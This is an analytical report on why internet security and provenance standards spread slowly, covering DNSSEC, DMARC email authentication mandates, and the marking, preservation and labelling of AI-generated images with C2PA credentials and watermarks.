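A browser that warned about every domain without DNSSEC would warn about more than nine in ten, including Google's. Browsers usually can't tell whether the resolver checked the DNSSEC signatures, so they have to verify the website themselves. Once they have done this through HTTPS, checking the address with DNSSEC adds little.

DANE, which puts a site's HTTPS key in its DNSSEC-signed records, would have made DNSSEC directly useful to browsers. Huston thinks it might have replaced certificate authorities if someone had proposed it in the mid-1990s. But by the time it arrived, websites and browsers already relied on certificate authorities, and a faster version in 2021 did not end that reliance.

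Free certificates made DANE even less attractive. In a 2019 mailing list debate, Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that registrars would not support DANE because it would cost them money. Viktor Dukhovni, a supporter of DANE, replied that Let's Encrypt had removed this obstacle by making certificates free. Hallam-Baker (2019) answered in *DNSSEC deployment incentives* that free certificates had also removed the reason to use DANE as a free alternative. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) identified 357,000 domains that used DNSSEC, DANE or a record restricting which CAs may issue certificates. About 41% of them used DNSSEC, but only about 1% used DANE.

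Designers of new features also avoid depending on DNSSEC. Encrypted Client Hello, for example, hides from the network which website a user is visiting. The browser needs a key from the DNS to do this, and DNSSEC would be the obvious way to protect that key. Huston notes that the feature's designers instead went to some effort to describe alternatives in the draft specification. If the feature required DNSSEC, hardly any websites could use it. But as long as no popular feature requires DNSSEC, domain owners have one less reason to sign their domains. Browser makers overcame a similar problem with HTTPS by restricting new features to secure sites, but far more of the web already used HTTPS at the time.

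### A new duty for certificate authorities

Certificate authorities (CAs) now have to take DNSSEC into account. They use the DNS to test whether an applicant controls a domain, so an attacker who forges the DNS answer may get a certificate for someone else's website. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), CAs have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has them, during this test since 15 March 2026. The same requirement applies when they look up CAA records, in which owners list the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain. Under the rule's text in *DNSSEC validation of CAA records*, a CA may not treat a failed check as permission to issue.

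This gives the owner a benefit that doesn't depend on visitors' resolvers. The benefit will grow in March 2027, when a further CA/Browser Forum rule (2026) will require CAs to obey more detailed CAA records. A bank, for example, will be able to restrict certificates to its own account at one CA and to one method of proving control of its domain. DNSSEC will prevent attackers from forging these instructions.

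The 2026 rule puts no pressure on domain owners who have not adopted DNSSEC. DigiCert, a large CA, told customers without DNSSEC that they had nothing to do, but warned those with a faulty setup that they might not get a certificate. Sucuri, a website security company, reports that a "small but noticeable chunk" of certificate requests has failed since it began to support the rule. Unlike Chrome's "Not secure" label, which penalised sites that had not adopted HTTPS, the rule penalises domains that have adopted DNSSEC and made a mistake. It therefore increases the risk of adopting DNSSEC as well as the benefit.

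### Redundant, or too hard to run?

Huston believes that HTTPS has made DNSSEC largely unnecessary. DNSSEC confirms that the user has the right address, but not that the connection reaches the right server. HTTPS, which is based on the SSL protocol that the browser company Netscape released in 1995, tests the server directly. If the server can prove its name, it hardly matters how the browser found it. The website and browser that have to implement HTTPS also get its benefits.

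With DNSSEC, registries, DNS operators and resolver operators all bear costs but gain little themselves. Signatures also make DNS answers larger, so some no longer fit in one packet and the resolver has to ask again over a slower connection. The move to quantum-resistant signatures will make answers larger still, and Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* warns that this can cause more retries. Huston concludes that DNSSEC in its current form is making no progress and that engineers might do better to drop it, though he is uneasy about giving up on a secure domain name system.

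HTTPS does not fully replace DNSSEC, however, because CAs use the DNS to decide who gets a certificate. Huston accepts that an attacker who hijacks a domain can mislead an automated CA. The DNS also holds other records that need protection, such as those for email authentication. SIDN says DNSSEC is no more complex than other common uses of cryptography, and cites .nl as proof that it can work on a large scale. But .nl reached that scale by paying registrars, which tends to support Huston's view that the benefits alone do not persuade registrars.

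Arends and Barbara Jantzen, who works on DNSSEC automation, think DNSSEC is still necessary. They say officials pushed organisations to adopt it before they were ready, notably in the US government's .gov domain in 2008 and 2009. In their view, the resulting outages gave DNSSEC a bad reputation that persisted even after the software had greatly improved. Arends describes engineers who left conferences keen to deploy it but whose managers read about it online and refused.

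Ramil Mastiyev puts more weight on the continuing work of maintaining DNSSEC. Mastiyev tested 905 domains in twelve sectors for CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026). About 34% of the government domains used DNSSEC, compared with 20% for the largest cloud companies and 3% for sports brands. The cloud companies have plenty of technical skill, so skill evidently isn't enough. Mastiyev suspects that DNSSEC survives where someone has the job of maintaining it. The survey cannot confirm this, because Mastiyev chose the sectors and organisations and did not examine who maintained the domains.

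### Automating the hand-off

Automation should help if the work is the main obstacle. Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, writing for APNIC, compare DNSSEC today with HTTPS before Let's Encrypt. In the system they recommend, the DNS operator publishes the DS record it wants in the domain's own records and signs it with the existing key. The registry or registrar verifies this signature and updates the parent, so nobody has to copy the record by hand. A new domain has no existing key, so the registry uses DNSSEC signatures on the DNS operator's own domain instead.

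The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2026 guidelines add two safeguards. The registry should reject an update that would make the domain fail validation. For a few days after each change, resolvers should store the DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes, so the owner can quickly undo a mistake.

The check on updates would not have prevented Albania's outage, because the operator removed the old key without first changing the DS record. Software that waited for the new DS record to take effect before removing the old key would have prevented it. Germany's outage, however, began inside an automated system. Automation can prevent many small manual errors, but a fault in a registry's software can affect millions of domains at once.

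Registries in Switzerland, the Czech Republic, Sweden and several other countries already automate DS updates successfully. The registries for .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval to do the same, and they were still waiting for it in August 2026. There are 159.4 million .com names, which make up 42% of all domains. If the share of .com names that are signed rose from 5% to 62%, the level in .nl, the worldwide share would rise from 7% to about 31%.

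So far it is hard to tell how much automation increases adoption, because the Czech and Swedish registries also paid registrars. Automation in .com without payments would be a better test. If the share of signed domains stayed near 5% even after DNS operators and registrars had adopted automation, this would suggest most owners see too little benefit in DNSSEC, however easy it is to run.

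## When receivers set the terms: email authentication

A mailbox provider can be stricter than a DNS resolver. A resolver that refused every unsigned domain would cut its users off from most of the web, but few readers will change mailbox providers over a missing newsletter, while the newsletter's sender may lose a customer. DMARC appeared in 2012, but the largest providers did not require any sender to use it until 2024. They had some reason for caution, since the checks also fail on some legitimate mail.

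### A forged message and a forwarded one

Suppose a criminal puts a bank's address in the "From" line but sends the message from another domain. The message passes both SPF and DKIM for that domain but not for the bank's, so it fails DMARC, and the receiver looks up the bank's policy.

Now the bank sends a genuine message to jones@alumni.example.edu, a former student's university address that forwards everything to a Gmail account. *RFC 9989 DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, discusses a case like this. Gmail receives the message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The bank's DKIM signature remains valid because the university has not changed the message, and the message passes DMARC, which needs only one matching pass. Without the signature, the genuine message would have failed DMARC, as the forgery did.

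Mailing lists cause more trouble. Many add a footer or tag the subject line, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature. They also put their own domain in the return address, so SPF passes for the list's domain rather than the author's.

| Message with the bank in the "From" line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |
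| Genuine, signed and forwarded unchanged | Fails | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| Genuine, unsigned and forwarded unchanged | Fails | No signature | Fails |
| Genuine, sent through a list that adds a footer | Passes for the list's domain | The bank's signature fails | Fails |

If the bank's policy is "reject", the receiver may refuse all three failing messages. This can harm mailing-list subscribers, who had no part in choosing the policy. When a subscriber's mailbox provider rejects mail from a list, the list's software may treat the address as invalid and unsubscribe them.

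The standard therefore requires domains that publish "reject" to sign their mail, and advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. It also forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Most list operators now instead use software that replaces the author's address in the "From" line with the list's own address or an altered version of the author's, such as bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Engineers have worked for a decade on ways to leave the "From" line unchanged, but none is in wide use.

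### Why owners choose "none"

*Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) says that the conflict with forwarding led many domain owners to choose policies weaker than "reject". An owner who publishes "none" cannot lose genuine mail through DMARC.

Before enforcing a policy, owners also have to find every service that sends mail in their name. Herr and Levine recommend starting with "none" and asking receivers for reports that show which servers send mail under the domain and whether their messages pass. Owners then fix the genuine senders that fail. This can take many months, because some services send mail only occasionally. Owners who still want "reject" for a domain with ordinary users should spend at least a month on "none" and then as long on "quarantine".

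Many domain owners never get the information they need for this. *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that only 49% of domains with a DMARC record asked for reports. Of those that did, 70% had the reports sent to another domain, usually that of a company that analyses them. Among the domains that did this, 26% had set it up wrongly and could not receive the reports. The reports are also hard to read without special software.

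### The slow years

DMARC spread slowly at first. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), which compiles earlier measurements, reports that 0.5% of the million most popular domains had it in 2014 and 5.1% in 2018. SPF, which is older, was already at 36.7% in 2014. Tatang and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum checked three lists of a million domains every month from December 2018 to May 2020 and found DMARC on about 11%. Around 70% of the records had a policy of "none" and 15% had "reject".

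Adoption was lower among less popular domains. In January 2023, Ashiq and colleagues found DMARC on 6.6% of .com domains and 9.6% of Sweden's .se domains that were set up to receive mail. These figures partly reflected the choices of a few companies. On one day in May 2022, the DNS provider dan.com withdrew the DMARC records of 1.3 million domains.

Government domains were an exception. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to adopt DMARC and to have a "reject" policy by 16 October 2018. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) puts compliance among civilian agencies at over 99%. Britain issued a similar directive, and Tatang and colleagues found high adoption among both governments' domains.

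### What the mailbox providers required

The large mailbox providers required less than the US government did but applied their rules to far more senders. The table lists the authentication rules for bulk senders.

| Provider | Start | Who must comply | Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2024 | Domains sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, which may say "none"; the "From" line must match the SPF or DKIM domain | Delays, spam folder or rejection, depending on the fault |
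| Yahoo | February 2024 | "Bulk" senders, with no published threshold | The same | Spam folder or rejection |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2025 | Domains sending 5,000 or more messages a day to its consumer accounts | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, which may say "none" | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. All senders must also use an encrypted connection and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and bulk senders must let people leave marketing lists with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that mail from subdomains counts towards the 5,000-message threshold, and that a domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Forwarded and mailing list messages are exempt from the rule on matching domains.

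Yahoo announced its rules in *An Update on Enforcing Email Standards*. People often apply the 5,000 figure to Yahoo too, but *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* (Dupont, 2026) notes that Yahoo does not publish a number. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets out its threshold and penalties, which cover addresses at outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*).

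Google enforced its rules gradually, and in November 2025 it stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections. Its FAQ lists permanent error codes for mail that fails SPF or DKIM, travels over an unencrypted connection or comes from a server with faulty address records, but none for a missing DMARC record. Google may slow down mail from a sender without one, and it refuses to help with that sender's delivery problems. Senders are therefore under less pressure to publish a DMARC record than to make SPF and DKIM work.

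### Before and after

The next table compares measurements of popular domains. "Enforced" means a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

| Date | Domains | With a DMARC record | Share of records enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Top million | 0.5% | Not given |
| 2018 | Top million | 5.1% | Not given |
| December 2018 to May 2020 | Three top-million lists | About 11% | About 30% |
| April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 47.0% |
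| July 2026 | Top million | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The last row comes from *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, in which Berezin analysed daily DNS snapshots collected by OpenINTEL, a Dutch research project. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of the top million domains published a DMARC record. Berezin sees a clear jump in adoption after the Google and Yahoo rules, but says that much of the internet stopped at the minimum. The plainest possible record, which contains only the version number and the policy "none", appeared on 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 had the same text without the final semicolon. Together these make up a fifth of all DMARC records. They include no address for receiving reports, so they cannot help domain owners prepare for enforcement.

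The enforced share had also fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. About 4,300 new records with "none" would have been enough to cause the fall, even if no one had weakened a policy. A month is also too short to establish a trend.

Over a longer period, enforcement has grown a great deal. In the Bochum study, 11% of domains had DMARC and about 30% of those enforced it, or roughly 3% of all domains. By July 2026, the share of all domains enforcing it had risen to more than 21%. The lists of domains differ, and the table has no top-million figure from just before the 2024 rules, so it cannot show how much of the increase the rules caused. But it shows that many owners went further than any mailbox provider required.

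### Who goes beyond the minimum?

*From Matrix to Metrics*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tracked how individual domains' policies changed. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues scanned the same 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. They sorted the valid records by how well they protected recipients and by whether the owner had asked for reports.

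Länge and colleagues used a stricter test than counting policies. They considered a domain fully protected only if it set "reject" for itself and all its subdomains, applied that policy to every failing message, and had reports sent to the owner. If an owner sets "reject" for example.com but "none" for its subdomains, a forger can still write from an invented address at support.example.com, so the researchers counted such a domain as unprotected.

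The share of all domains that met this standard rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months. The share with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. Most domains (89%) kept the same configuration throughout.

Of the 4,069 domains that began without a DMARC record and then published a valid one, 63% started with a configuration that protected nobody, while 37% went straight to enforcement. Half of the 63% did not ask for reports either, and Länge and colleagues see no advantage in such a record except that it may satisfy Google, Yahoo or Microsoft. Among the 19,625 domains that began the study with reports but no protection, at least 2,225, or 11%, were enforcing a policy by December.

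A minimum rule therefore seems to bring most new adopters only to the minimum, though a minority go further. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* reports a similar pattern among the company's customers. The vast majority of domains that arrived after the Google and Yahoo announcement stayed at "none", and dmarcian expects them to remain there until the rules become stricter. dmarcian sells tools for moving to enforcement, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but its observation agrees with the independent data.

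Länge and colleagues also found 185 domains that adopted a "quarantine" policy with reports and later appeared to have no DMARC record. They suspect that the policy had caught too much genuine mail, but some of these cases may be errors because the study counted a domain as having no record whenever the scanner could not reach it. Only about 1% of DMARC records were invalid, so simple mistakes do not explain the general lack of protection. Most unprotected domains had no record, and nearly all the others had a valid record with a weak policy.

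The US order shows that a stricter rule can produce stricter policies, but federal agencies are a special case. The government could order them to do the work and accept the risk of losing some mail. They also had a year to prepare, and a tax office is an obvious target for impersonation. A mailbox provider that demanded "reject" would impose it on shops, schools and clubs, many of which have nobody to trace a missing message.

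A general duty to improve security may achieve little without a specific technical requirement. Chile's cybersecurity law took effect in January 2025, but when Mellafe examined the 915 organisations that Chile had designated as vital, 84% had faults in their email authentication. Mellafe recommends a rule like the American one and cites the UK, where a public-sector programme brought email authentication to nearly all government domains. The comparison with the US is loose, because Chile's list includes many private companies and had existed only since December 2025.

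### Why the providers do not demand more

When a reader asked why Microsoft accepted a DMARC policy of "none", Microsoft replied under its announcement that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without major disruption. It had left out business accounts for now because companies' complex mail systems can break DMARC.

Mailbox providers also hear from their own users when legitimate mail disappears. One customer, commenting on Microsoft's announcement, wrote about buying event tickets with a personal address that had forwarded to Outlook.com for more than twenty years. The first two emails arrived, but the one needed to open the tickets did not, and the customer blamed Microsoft's new rules. The customer was guessing at the cause, but forwarding can produce this kind of failure, and neither the ticket seller nor the customer may know how to fix it.

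Google has been careful with its own domain too. Tatang and colleagues found that gmail.com published a policy of "none", and Google later announced in its sender guidelines that it would move to "quarantine". This follows the standard's advice not to use "reject" for a domain with many ordinary users.

A "none" record without reports "protects nobody", as Berezin writes, but the mandates also require working SPF and DKIM. Once nearly all legitimate bulk mail passes these checks, a provider can treat failures with more suspicion, whatever the domain owner's policy. Google can already reject bulk mail or send it to spam when the "From" line does not match, though it makes an exception for mailing lists. Some of the protection may therefore come from receivers' own rules, which a count of DMARC policies does not include.

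### A logo as a reward

BIMI, short for Brand Indicators for Message Identification, gives domain owners a reason to move to an enforcement policy. A company with such a policy can have its logo appear next to its messages in Gmail and some other mail services. Gmail also requires the company to buy a certificate that ties the logo to its domain.

The two kinds of certificate are the Verified Mark Certificate and the Common Mark Certificate, which is easier to get. Gmail shows the logo with either kind but adds a check mark only with a Verified Mark Certificate, according to slides by the internet provider Internet Initiative Japan.

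A marketing department can see a logo and may be willing to pay for it, whereas most of the company never sees the forgeries that are blocked. The company benefits from having its logo shown even if few others use BIMI. But the certificate makes BIMI less attractive to a small firm, which may have no well-known logo and little trouble with forgery. Free certificates removed this kind of obstacle for HTTPS, but checking who owns a logo is harder to automate than checking who controls a domain.

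BIMI probably does less for readers. Gmail also shows ordinary profile pictures, which have no check mark, in the same place as BIMI logos. To rely on BIMI, a reader has to know the difference and notice when the mark is missing, and browser users were bad at this with the padlock. Internet Initiative Japan itself considers a "reject" policy more important than the logo, because it keeps forged mail from reaching the reader.

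### Do the rules favour large providers?

Google and Microsoft set rules for everyone who sends mail to their users, and they also sell email hosting. A company that finds the rules too difficult to follow can solve the problem by buying that hosting. Critics therefore worry that the rules push out people who run their own mail servers.

Email has become more concentrated. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that received mail ran their own server, according to Berezin. By July 2026 only 22.4% did, while Google handled incoming mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%. An outage or policy change at either company now affects a large part of the world's email. Berezin also thinks the remaining independent operators find it harder to get their mail accepted.

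Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family members, describes the problem in a comment on Berezin's article. Gmail often marks Kamath's messages as spam, and according to Hotmail, the server is on a block list. Kamath has considered a "quarantine" policy but fears it would make matters worse, and he has no time to process the reports.

The timing makes it unlikely that the mandates are the main cause of this concentration. Jukka Ruohonen found that Google and Microsoft handled mail for about 24% of popular domains in 2019, more than four years before the first rules took effect. Their share grew by about two percentage points a year, reaching 38.6% in 2026. The two studies counted slightly differently, and these figures cannot show whether growth sped up after 2024, but the trend was well established by then.

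The rules are also fairly light for small senders. Someone who sends a few dozen messages a day to Gmail needs only SPF or DKIM, and publishing the records costs nothing beyond the domain. Berezin told Kamath that a free program, parsedmarc, can put DMARC reports into a convenient format after an evening's work. That much work is reasonable for an engineer, but the program is less helpful to a small shop.

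Kamath's main difficulty was with the providers' private spam filters and block lists. With a published requirement, a small operator at least knows what to fix. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal from its block list, but Berezin says that senders sometimes get a standard reply or no answer. Clear reasons for each rejection and a working appeal would probably help independent operators more than dropping the DMARC requirement, which does not apply to most of them.

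## Finding where provenance data is lost between maker and viewer

A mailbox provider checks each message when it arrives and can tell the sender what was wrong. A picture may pass through a phone, a laptop, an editing program and a social network before anything checks it, and its maker never learns whether its provenance data was lost on the way. The largest AI developers now mark the images their tools produce, but in a March 2026 test five big platforms labelled, on average, fewer than half of such images. News sites still carry almost no signed provenance data.

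### AI developers

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024. In May 2026, it became a C2PA-conformant producer, which makes its credentials easier for other programs to recognise. It also began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer interface. Audio followed on 31 July and text, in the EU only, in October.

Google (2026) also lists the chip maker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs as SynthID partners. By May, Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026).

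Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, on material from its tools. According to a review of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union, EBU (2026), Reuters tested Meta's detector in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Meta also sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March its website, meta.ai, did not seem to add Content Credentials. It instead used an older, unsigned label, a text field called Digital Source Type from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

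| Developer | Metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials | SynthID |
| Google | Content Credentials | SynthID |
| Meta | IPTC's Digital Source Type field | Content Seal |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut) | Content Credentials | Its own |

Two developers can use the same watermark without sharing a detector. The EBU reports that Google's detector recognises only content from Google's tools, and OpenAI's detector only content from OpenAI's tools. Checking whether a picture came from any of the four developers in the table therefore requires four detectors. If none of them finds a watermark, the picture could still have come from a fifth developer, or from an older model that did not add watermarks.

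Many smaller developers had no public detector. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS carried out a census of thirteen large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to offer a public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

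Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. A developer can build a watermark into the software, but a user who controls the software can usually remove it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that keeping records of who generated what also fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers. Without a watermark or a record, a checker can only look for statistical traces of AI generation. Nvidia has built such a detector for video, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

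### Cameras and phones

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It followed with the SL3-S in January 2025. Sony announced a camcorder that year for work that needs proof of authenticity and launched a C2PA system for video in October, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026). Nikon and Canon have also adopted the standard.

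These are mostly expensive cameras for professionals and enthusiasts. Phones could spread credentials much further because far more people take pictures with them. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 signs photos in its built-in camera app, and that Google said in May 2026 it would soon do the same for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

Fstoppers also reports that the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had more than 6,000 members in early 2026. Campaigners for the standard often cite this figure, but members do not have to sign any pictures, so it is a better measure of interest than of adoption.

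### Losses before and during upload

A file can lose its credentials before it reaches a platform. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) describes saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploading it to a different platform. Saving it was enough to remove the metadata that many services use for their labels, even though Mantzarlis was not trying to hide where the video came from.

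Platforms then usually make smaller, faster-loading copies of the files they receive, and software that does not support C2PA leaves the manifest out of these copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that most upload paths remove credentials, while Young and colleagues say only that some social media sites do. Young and colleagues list a fairly simple remedy, for platforms and editing tools to preserve the manifest.

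A platform can also read the manifest, add a label and then remove the manifest from the copy it publishes. Its own users see the label, but if one of them downloads the picture and posts it somewhere else, the second platform has no manifest to read. A label therefore doesn't prove that the platform passes the data on.

Watermarks are more durable, but detecting them can also fail. The EBU saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. Heavy compression and filters can also make the detector fail, and people have published tools that they claim remove SynthID.

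### Indicator's two audits

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms keep their promises to label AI content. For the first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

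Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the second audit, from March 2026. Its author made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The five results average about 46%, which suggests progress since October, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different content.

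An analysis by IPTC (2026) shows which developers' content each platform recognised. The table combines it with Indicator's overall results.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Recognised |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | Not given | None |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not given | Not given | None |
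| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Probably none | Probably none | Some |

LinkedIn looked for Content Credentials but ignored the older IPTC field, so it missed everything from Meta. Instagram seemed to look for the IPTC field but ignore Content Credentials. Pinterest looked for both but could not interpret Google's credentials. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's manifests are more complex.

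If the three developers supplied equal shares of the test content, a platform that read two developers' formats perfectly and missed the third would score 67%, which is what LinkedIn and Pinterest scored. Their failures therefore look more like missing support for one developer's format than random losses. This is encouraging, because one software update could fix every failure in a column of the table. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also mattered, so the formats don't explain all the failures.

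Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the skill to implement C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Google and Pinterest had each done some of the work, but their implementations did not match, which suggests that companies also need to coordinate better. IPTC recommends that AI developers write the information in both the C2PA manifest and the older field. This would take developers little work and require nothing from the platforms. In the March test, it would have let LinkedIn recognise Meta's images and Pinterest recognise Google's.

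A platform that shows no label may still have read the data. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, said after the first audit that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Indicator measured what viewers saw, so its results combine the last three steps of end-to-end coverage.

The results may have improved since March. In May, YouTube began automatically labelling AI-generated videos even if their creators don't disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). TechSpot reported that month that Instagram would soon support C2PA labels. Instagram did worst in March and apparently didn't read C2PA at all, so adding support there could matter more than further progress at LinkedIn.

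### Almost no credentials on news sites

News publishers have an obvious reason to prove where their photographs came from, and because they control their own websites, they can keep provenance data without a social platform's permission. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports how many do, using a program that collects images from news sites around the world and checks them for manifests.

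| Run | Images with a manifest | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2026 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 3 June 2026 | 5 | 0.10% |
| 15 June 2026 | 15 | 0.22% |
| 1 July 2026 | 15 | 0.22% |

The July run covered 6,845 images. The threefold rise in June is weak evidence of growth, because the counts are tiny and the sample had also grown from roughly 5,000 images.

Even 0.22% overstates the share of press photographs that carry credentials. Four of the fifteen images were on IPTC's website. The AI company OpenAI signed six of the fifteen, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. None had a camera maker as its main signer, although an image that Adobe's software signed could have come from a camera that signs its photographs.

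Thirteen of the fifteen manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another belonged to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says the usual cause of such changes is a content delivery network that re-encodes pictures. The program can count only manifests that are still there, so one broken manifest in fifteen may understate the loss. If a network or publishing system removes the manifest, the picture looks the same as one that nobody ever signed.

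For the same reason, the crawl can't show whether photographers aren't signing their pictures or publishers are losing the signatures. It does limit the possibilities, because if cameras had signed just 1% of the pictures and every manifest had survived, IPTC would have found about 68 manifests.

### An AI image and a press photograph

These results allow a rougher but more realistic version of the earlier calculation of end-to-end coverage, this time for AI-generated images posted on Indicator's five platforms. My guesses are that 70% of these images come from a tool that marks them, and that 60% of the marked images reach the platform with readable metadata. For checking and showing combined, I use the 46% average from March. This may count some losses twice, because a few of Indicator's own files may have lost their metadata before upload.

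Second, a reader sees a press photograph on a news site. Assume that cameras sign 5% of these photographs and that 4% of the signed ones keep their manifests through editing and publication. Then 0.2% of the photographs are published with their manifests, which is close to IPTC's result, though other combinations of guesses would fit just as well. Assume also that one reader in ten has a program that checks and shows credentials.

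| | AI image | Press photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Signal attached | 70% | 5% |
| Arrives intact | 60% | 4% |
| Checked and shown | 46% | 10% |
| **End-to-end coverage** | **19%** | **0.02%** |
| If every maker attached it | 28% | 0.4% |
| If none were lost on the way | 32% | 0.5% |
| If it were always checked and shown | 42% | 0.2% |

For the AI image, the platform's decision limits coverage most, as long as the two guessed rates are both above 46%. Coverage for an individual user also depends heavily on which platform they use. It is 28% with LinkedIn's rate of 67%, and 6% with Instagram's 14%.

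Reading watermarks would help with a different step. If platforms also checked for SynthID and similar marks, and 90% of marked images arrived with some readable signal, coverage would rise from 19% to 29%. But each platform would need access to the detectors, some of which belong to its competitors.

For the press photograph, no single improvement would achieve much. Even if every browser checked credentials, readers would see a result for only one photograph in 500. If cameras signed every photograph and publishers kept every manifest, readers would see a result for 10% of photographs with no change in browsers. A publisher could start before signing cameras are common by making sure that its own editing and delivery software keeps manifests. The benefit would be small at first, which probably explains why few have done this.

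All these rates are for people who are not trying to deceive anyone. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that signed metadata is easy to remove. Coverage of a determined forger's content could therefore be close to zero, even if every platform preserved and displayed the metadata it received.

### Apple's digital negative

In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, a provenance system that does not use C2PA. It is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199. Apple (2026) argues that cameras using C2PA sign a picture too late, after software has processed it. An attacker who takes over the phone's operating system, or feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, could get a valid signature on a fake.

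Signing the sensor's output immediately would avoid this, but raw sensor data is not yet a viewable picture. Apple therefore splits the process in two, much as a film photographer first exposes a negative and then develops it:

1. **In the factory**, each image sensor generates its own pair of keys. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. **Taking the picture.** The photographer chooses Reference mode, and the sensor restarts in a state where its software cannot change the pixels. It signs the raw data before passing it to the phone. A separate security chip signs details such as the zoom setting.
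3. **Fixing the time.** The phone regularly collects signed timestamps from Apple, on average every 15 minutes. It adds the latest one to the picture as the earliest possible time, and then requests another as the latest possible time.
4. **Developing.** If the photographer wants a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data that Apple itself cannot see. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, and do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable. They then sign it with Apple's own signature.

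Suppose a photographer at a protest takes a picture at 14:07. The phone's last timestamp is from 13:58 and the next arrives at 14:08, so the picture was taken in those ten minutes. If the network is down until 18:00, the system can still narrow the time, but only to a four-hour period.

The photographer gets a normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a reference image beside it. If they remove a bystander from the normal photo, the bystander is still in the reference image.

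In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the feature the most reliable method yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. He particularly praises signing at the sensor, separating trust from identity, and being able to respond if the system fails. Sam Gregory is the executive director of WITNESS, which started building its own tools for trustworthy photography about fifteen years ago. He also worked on C2PA's guidance on possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

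Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. This protection matters most for people who photograph abuses by police or soldiers. A C2PA manifest can likewise leave out the photographer's name, but a signature tied to one camera could still link that person's pictures.

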